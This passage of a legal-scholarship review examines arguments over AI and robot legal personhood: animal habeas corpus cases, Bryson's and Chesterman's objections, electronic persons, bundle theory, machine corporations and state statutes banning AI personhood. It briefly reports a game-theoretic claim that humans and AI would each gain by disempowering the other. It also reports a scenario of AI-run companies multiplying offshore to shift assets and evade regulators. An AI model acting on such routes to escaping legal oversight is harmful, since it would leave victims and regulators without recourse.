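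On 5 October 2026, a Pennsylvania appeal court reached the same outcome without relying on duties. In *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Zoological Society of Pittsburgh*, Kunselman (2026) adopted a trial judge's view that five elephants were not persons under the state's statutes or the ordinary dictionary meaning. She herself reasoned that the elephants were chattels, and that chattels have no right to habeas corpus. The decision does not set a precedent. Solaiman could cite it to show that the law treats both animals and robots as property, but Kunselman gives no reason why the law should continue to do so.

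The Hawaiʻi Supreme Court may yet decide differently. It heard argument on 9 November 2026 about Mari and Vaigai, two elephants at the Honolulu Zoo (Angarone, 2026, *Hawaiʻi Supreme Court Weighs Who Is Worthy Of Freedom From Captivity*). Their lawyers want the court to declare them eligible for a hearing on whether they can go free. The case was still undecided that week (Ladao, 2026, *The Hawaiʻi Supreme Court to decide on the rights of elephants*).

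Fahey, now retired, supports the elephants in *Brief of Amicus Curiae the Honorable Eugene M. Fahey* (2026). He argues that a right to bodily liberty need not depend on the ability to bear duties, and that courts should look at a being's autonomy and capacity for self-determination. If the court agreed, Solaiman could no longer say that American courts treat these traits as irrelevant.

All of these cases are about habeas corpus, which limits what they can show about personhood in general. The court in *Lavery* noted that no nonhuman entity had obtained habeas corpus, and some of the cases it cited for this involved companies. A company has no body to release from detention, but it is still a legal person. The dispute about robots mainly concerns property, contracts and liability, so a refusal to let an animal challenge its confinement is weak evidence about whether a robot could be sued.

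### Robots that can follow commands

Solaiman's comparison works only if robots, like chimpanzees, are unable to perform duties. The most capable AI systems can no longer be well described as having limited, programmed self-control. The evaluator METR measures the length of tasks that AI models can complete half the time, based on how long the tasks take a skilled person. In March 2025 the limit was about an hour, and models have since gone well past it.

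METR's results show that some machines can take an instruction in ordinary language and carry it out over many steps that nobody programmed individually. The tasks are largely software tasks, so the results are weak evidence about a robot arm in a factory and do not measure obedience to the law. Suppose the law gives a company one month to send customers copies of their data on request. An AI agent could read the rule, find each customer's records, remove other people's details and send the copies before the deadline. Hobbes excluded animals because they do not understand our speech, which would be a poor reason to exclude this agent.

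The company still bears the duty in this example, so the agent has an ability but not a legal status. But the court in *Lavery* ruled against chimpanzees because they lacked such an ability. An AI agent differs from chimpanzees on that point, and its failures would have to be judged by how often it breaks the rules it can follow. Machen, whom Solaiman cites on the law's commands, might object that only a being with feeling and volition truly understands a command. Solaiman would then need to argue that AI systems lack feeling, and the chimpanzee cases can't support that argument because nobody in them doubted that chimpanzees have feelings.

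Accountability is a harder requirement for an AI agent to meet. A court can order the operator to change the agent or switch it off, but an agent with no assets cannot compensate anybody, and it may have nothing it would mind losing. Solaiman expects fear of liability to produce obedience. Training can also make an agent obey, but if the agent disobeys, a fine may have no effect on it. A guardian and a reserve fund could pay the victim, but they would not give the agent a reason to behave better.

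The New York courts turned chimpanzees away because chimpanzees cannot perform duties, although they plainly have interests that a right could protect. An AI agent can perform many duties but may have no interests of its own. Solaiman cites Solum for the view that robots lack desires and interests, and Salmond for the view that a holder of rights must have interests. Together, these views would give him a different reason to deny rights, one that applies even to a robot that follows every legal command.

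## How later writers and lawmakers have used or rejected the argument

In December 2016, within weeks of the online publication of Solaiman's article, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson called it brilliant in a blog post. She credited Solaiman with an argument she had been making in public talks, that AI cannot be a legal person because a well-designed AI cannot suffer.

Bryson argues that a legal person must care about the penalties courts can impose, such as the loss of time or social status, because courts have to be able to coerce people. She accepts definitions of "knowing" and "asserting" one's rights that are loose enough for a machine to do both, but she doesn't think a well-designed AI system would suffer. She defines suffering as something so unpleasant that one would avoid it, and points out that designers build good AI systems out of separate modules. They could isolate and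 remove any module that produced something like pain, so she concludes that this would not be suffering. She makes an exception for a machine copied from the whole body of a person or animal, but thinks such a machine should never be a legal product.

Solaiman's article does not make Bryson's argument that a machine that didn't mind losing money would not fear a fine. He comes closest in his reply to Hallevy, where he objects that fining a penniless robot would cost nobody anything. Giving the robot money would answer that objection but not Bryson's. She says she goes further than Solaiman, who concluded only that robots were not yet competent to be persons.

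Solaiman's argument is weaker than the paper suggests. Anaesthetists can switch off human pain, but the pain is still suffering until they do. A penalty deters if it changes behaviour, so a machine that reliably acted to avoid fines could be deterred even if it felt nothing.

Bryson also accepts a consequence that Solaiman does not discuss. She writes that animals and "some incapacitated humans" are not legal persons because they cannot know and claim their rights. This is consistent with the test but wrong about the law, which treats newborns and comatose adults as persons.

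In March 2017, the month New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person, Bryson added a note on how a river could qualify. She argued that damaging an idol makes its worshippers suffer, so a river can be a legal person if a society has in effect declared it an idol. She attributes this argument to Solaiman too, although he treated an idol's rights as those of its managers. Her version is closer to the Supreme Court of India's view that worshippers are the human beings who ultimately benefit. It may also cover more than she wants, because a robot that a community revered would qualify on the same grounds.

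### Electronic persons and the Tin Council

On 16 February 2017 the European Parliament adopted its Civil Law Rules on Robotics, which were not binding. In one paragraph, it asked the Commission to consider making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". An earlier version had stated that robots' autonomy made the ordinary liability rules insufficient, but the adopted text left that question open.

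Bryson and two legal scholars, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant, replied in *Of, for, and by the people* (2017), published in the same journal volume as Solaiman's article. They say they use his account of legal personhood, which they reduce to two conditions. A legal person must be able to know and execute its rights, and must be subject to the legal sanctions that ordinarily apply to humans.

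Their condition about sanctions changes Solaiman's test from whether a candidate can perform duties to whether anybody can enforce them. A perfectly obedient robot that nobody could penalise might pass his test but would fail theirs.

They also treat personhood as a fiction that a legal system can confer on almost anything when this serves its purposes. An entity can also have some legal rights and duties without the rest. Corporations in the United States have most of the constitutional rights of human beings but cannot invoke the right against self-incrimination at a criminal trial. In 1948 the United Nations General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether the UN could bring a claim against a state. The court advised that it could, because the UN was an international person, though it did not have all the rights of a state. These examples count against Solaiman's use of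 Jaffe's "all-or-nothing" remark to reject partial personhood for robots.

They also create a difficulty for the two conditions, because if a legislature can make anything a person, knowing one's rights cannot be a requirement. Ecuador's constitution gives nature a right to respect and lets anyone in the country sue to protect it. In 2011 private citizens used this right to stop a provincial government from expanding a road that was damaging a watershed, even though a watershed cannot know its rights. The conditions make more sense as advice to legislators about which persons to create, and the three authors mostly use them this way.

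They advise against creating electronic persons, mainly because people would use them as liability shields. A company could give its riskiest work to robots so that the robots would be liable instead of the company. Courts can hold a company's owners liable for its obligations but rarely do, and they may have no rule for doing the same with a new kind of person.

The paper's main example is the International Tin Council, an organisation through which a group of states tried to corner the world tin market. When the price of tin collapsed, the Council could not pay its debts, and its creditors tried to recover the money from the member states. In 1989 the House of Lords found no rule of English or international law that made the members liable, so the creditors had claims only against an organisation with no money. The paper suggests robots could be worse, because there may be no human being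 who directs a robot once it is running. A robot can also run out of money, and sending it to prison would serve no purpose.

The Tin Council's creditors lost because no rule made the members pay. A statute on electronic persons could include such a rule, and the authors concede that very careful planning might make robots accountable. This supports their warning about badly designed legal persons, but not their final position that synthetic entities should never become persons "either in law or fact".

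That position rests partly on a preference for human beings, which the authors call speciesism and defend as mild. If equally weighty moral rights conflict, they want the law to side with humans. *Tool or Colleague?* quotes Samir Chopra and Laurence White's opposing view that denying personhood to autonomous AI agents would at best be "a chauvinistic preservation of a special status for biological creatures like us".

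The European Parliament did not pursue electronic personality. According to *Multi-Jurisdictional Legal Identity Assurance for Capability Gating* (2026), it has since treated civil liability for AI as a matter for accountable persons, without giving the system legal personality. EU laws now place duties on the people and companies involved with an AI system. Solaiman and Bryson wanted this outcome, but it is not evidence that either of them brought it about.

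### The orthodox theory and the bundle theory

Legal theorists disagree about what a legal person is. According to the orthodox theory, it is anything to which the law gives rights or duties. Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, calls this the dominant view and notes that it allows almost anything to be a person. If the theory is right, Solaiman is wrong to require awareness and choice, and wrong to require both rights and duties. A robot would become a person as soon as a statute gave it a single right.

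This theory of personhood may count too many beings as persons. Under the interest theory of rights, laws against cruelty already give chimpanzees rights, so chimpanzees would be persons, which no New York court has accepted. A defender of the personhood theory has to say that cruelty laws impose duties concerning animals without giving them rights.

Kurki's bundle theory treats legal personhood as a cluster of separable legal positions, called incidents, which include having fundamental rights and being open to liability. A newborn has the protective incidents but is not answerable for her conduct. A legislature could let people sue a robot without giving the robot any protection. On this view, Solaiman's three attributes fairly describe a competent adult, but he is wrong to require them of every legal person.

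In *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences*, a chapter of a 2019 book, Kurki argues that even under the bundle theory, idols and rivers are not legal persons, whatever legislatures or courts declare. In Kurki's view, they are not of ultimate value, which means roughly that they do not matter for their own sake. They therefore cannot hold *claim-rights*, the rights that correspond to duties others owe to the holder. Some human groups can hold claim-rights because the group is a shared project of its members. This resembles Solaiman's explanation of corporations, but Kurki does not extend it to idols.

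Kurki thinks an AI system could hold claim-rights if it were of ultimate value. So Solaiman accepts idols as legal persons and excludes robots, while Kurki excludes idols and leaves the question open for AI. Kurki's position is hard to reconcile with Indian law, under which a deity now owns the site at Ayodhya. Kurki would have to say that the court was really arranging the rights of human beings under the deity's name.

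In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) turn a similar idea into a policy proposal. They describe personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that societies confer to solve practical problems. They want to separate these and assign different ones to different AI systems, which would give those systems the kind of intermediate status that Solaiman rejected.

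### Fictional persons and legal identity

Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, cite Solaiman but are much more favourable to AI personhood than he is. They start from the law's division between subjects, which have rights and duties, and objects, which have neither. To support this, they quote Jaffe's "all-or-nothing" remark from *Stanley* and refer readers to Solaiman. They infer that lawmakers will have to classify advanced AI systems as one or the other, because intermediate statuses make the law incoherent. They use slavery as a warning, since the law treated slaves as persons in some respects and as objects in others.

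They then divide legal persons into two kinds. The law *creates* fictional persons, such as companies, and can change their rights or dissolve them when convenient. It *recognises* non-fictional persons, such as human beings, whose basic rights follow from what they are and cannot be withdrawn. Their term for this recognition is *legal identity*. "Giving rights to AI" could mean either. A legislature deciding whether to create a fictional person can ask what would be useful to everyone else, but one deciding whether to recognise a non-fictional person has to ask what that being deserves.

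Alexander and colleagues cite Solaiman again on idols, agreeing that making an idol a person mainly reorganises the rights and duties of existing people, who become its caretakers and can sue on its behalf. They say the same about rivers, where the legal person is strictly an organisation connected with the river, not the water. Ships are not persons even in this limited sense, because a lawsuit against a ship gives the court power over the property but gives the ship no rights. If this is correct, ships are a weaker precedent for robot personhood than Bryant Smith's account of them suggests.

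The authors want to keep classifying the systems of 2025 as objects, although they think this classification is under strain. In one Florida case, the plaintiff blamed the company behind a chatbot for harm the chatbot's words had caused, while the company implied in its reply that the user was responsible. The authors expect much harder cases if robots become more like people, for example when somebody wants to marry a companion robot or leave it an inheritance. They tentatively conclude that legal identity may be the most coherent status for a small class of advanced, humanlike systems. They don't think fictional personhood would be a step towards it, because a company cannot be upgraded into a human being.

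Their argument depends heavily on the claim that the law has no middle ground, but Bryson, Diamantis and Grant gave examples of legal persons with very different sets of rights. The authors could accept those examples because they concern fictional persons, whose rights a legislature can choose. But then a limited fictional status for robots is not obviously incoherent.

### Companies without people

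Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, takes a position close to that of Bryson, Diamantis and Grant, and cites them. Chesterman argues that most legal systems could give AI systems legal personality, but that none has to and all should refrain for now. Chesterman draws the same contrast between corporations and AI systems as Solaiman, and also fears that manufacturers would escape liability. Chesterman adds that AI systems can already take part in commerce without personhood. Statutes recognise contracts that software concludes and treat the software's acts as those of its user.

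*Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (Solum, 2026) reproduces an abstract in which Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank makes the liability-shield argument in economic terms. Zucca argues that AI entities cost almost nothing to create, so an owner can divide a business among many of them and leave each with very little money. Many entities also run on the same model, so a single defect can make all of them cause harm at once.

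Suppose an operator makes each of its 1,000 delivery robots a separate legal person with a £5,000 reserve and no insurance. A faulty software update causes 200 of them to injure one person each, and each victim is owed £40,000. The claims total £8 million, but the victims can reach only the reserves of the 200 robots involved, which hold £1 million. If one company owned the whole fleet, the victims could also reach the other £4 million. Requiring every robot to hold a minimum reserve does not solve this problem, because the operator can still keep the robots' funds separate.

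Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue for the opposite policy. They use game theory to claim that under current law, humans and advanced AI systems would each do best by disempowering or destroying the other. If AI systems could make contracts and hold property, as corporations can, both sides would have something to gain from continuing to trade. Salib and Goldstein base their argument on how rights would change an AI system's behavior, rather than on whether it has the abilities that Solaiman considers necessary for personhood. Their proposal would fail if an AI system could take what it wanted more easily than trade for it.

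Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, reject both ways for an AI to become a person. They argue that human personhood is grounded in consciousness, specifically in a lasting subject who has good and bad experiences. They think current AI systems are unlikely to be conscious, and that any consciousness they did have would be the wrong kind, partly because the systems operate as swarms. They are asking whether a machine deserves protection, whereas Bryson's similar concern with suffering was about whether penalties would work on one.

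Their other target is the *machine corporation*, a company run by AI with no human in charge. Hoel explains that such an AI would gain the rights companies have accumulated over centuries, including the right to spend money on elections, without a court having to decide whether the AI itself was a person.

Markovic (2026), in *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law*, describes a scenario in which thousands of AI-run companies register in the Marshall Islands and do business in the United States or Europe. When a regulator pursues one company, the others challenge the regulator in court, move that company's assets out of reach and set up new companies to hold them. A machine corporation would risk only a fine or dissolution, whereas a human manager has to consider the risk of prison.

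Machine corporations are a serious problem for Solaiman's account of corporate personhood because they would have no humans behind them. He would have to deny that such a company was a proper legal person, even with a valid certificate of incorporation. Hoel and Aguirre want a rule that no company may operate unless an identifiable human being genuinely controls it and answers for its conduct. That rule would make Solaiman's description of corporations true by law. They admit they have not worked out how to stop people from taking money to pose as the responsible human.

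A draft bill in Delaware that has cleared a legislative subcommittee would let AI agents manage companies. In Argentina, the government has sent Congress a bill for "non-human corporations" that could sign contracts and hold assets without human shareholders. But Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* that even the most autonomous version needs a human legal representative, and a human promoter with unlimited liability for the company's obligations at its formation.

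California has dealt with part of Solaiman's worry about liability without deciding whether AI systems are legal persons. Since 1 January 2026, a defendant there who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend against a claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm on its own.

### Statutes that forbid personhood

A 2022 Idaho law denies personhood to AI, animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements". A 2024 Utah law forbids any governmental entity to grant or recognise legal personhood for a similar but longer list of things. By late 2026 at least four states prohibited AI personhood, according to Hoel and Aguirre.

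These laws deny robots personhood, as Solaiman wanted, but without his test of what a robot can do. An Idaho judge would not need to ask whether a robot understood the law's commands or could pay compensation. This is consistent with Solaiman's theory, because he says that courts look to the capability of rights and duties when no statute defines a person.

The sponsors of the Idaho and Utah laws had different reasons from Solaiman's. Tammy Nichols, who introduced the Idaho bill, warned her colleagues about orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots. Walt Brooks, the Utah sponsor, said of his bill, "It identifies 'personhood' as a human being, and that's it." According to *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, the legislative history of both laws suggests a belief that personhood for anything other than *Homo sapiens* dilutes human rights.

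Liebman, who directs an animal-law programme, points out that the laws do not do this, since corporations remain persons in both states. An early version of a similar bill in North Dakota did include corporations in its prohibition, but legislators replaced the prohibition with a general definition of "person" before passing the bill. Liebman argues that the statutes fit neither of the leading theories and show that personhood has no stable legal meaning. In this view, legislators use the word to decide who should matter, so courts should stop leaving questions about nonhuman personhood to legislators.

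The criticism of Brooks is fair, but the statutes are less of a problem for the orthodox theory than Liebman suggests. If personhood depends on what the law confers, a legislature can refuse to confer it. The statutes conflict with the theory only if the same state gives an AI system a right or a duty while denying that it is a person.

The bans also have little effect on machine corporations. Markovic notes that a machine corporation would be an ordinary company run by software, so a state could recognise the company without granting anything to the AI. Linda Halsey, whose 2024 article Liebman cites, sees a conflict and argues that Idaho should repeal its ban on AI personhood because companies operated through AI are already persons.
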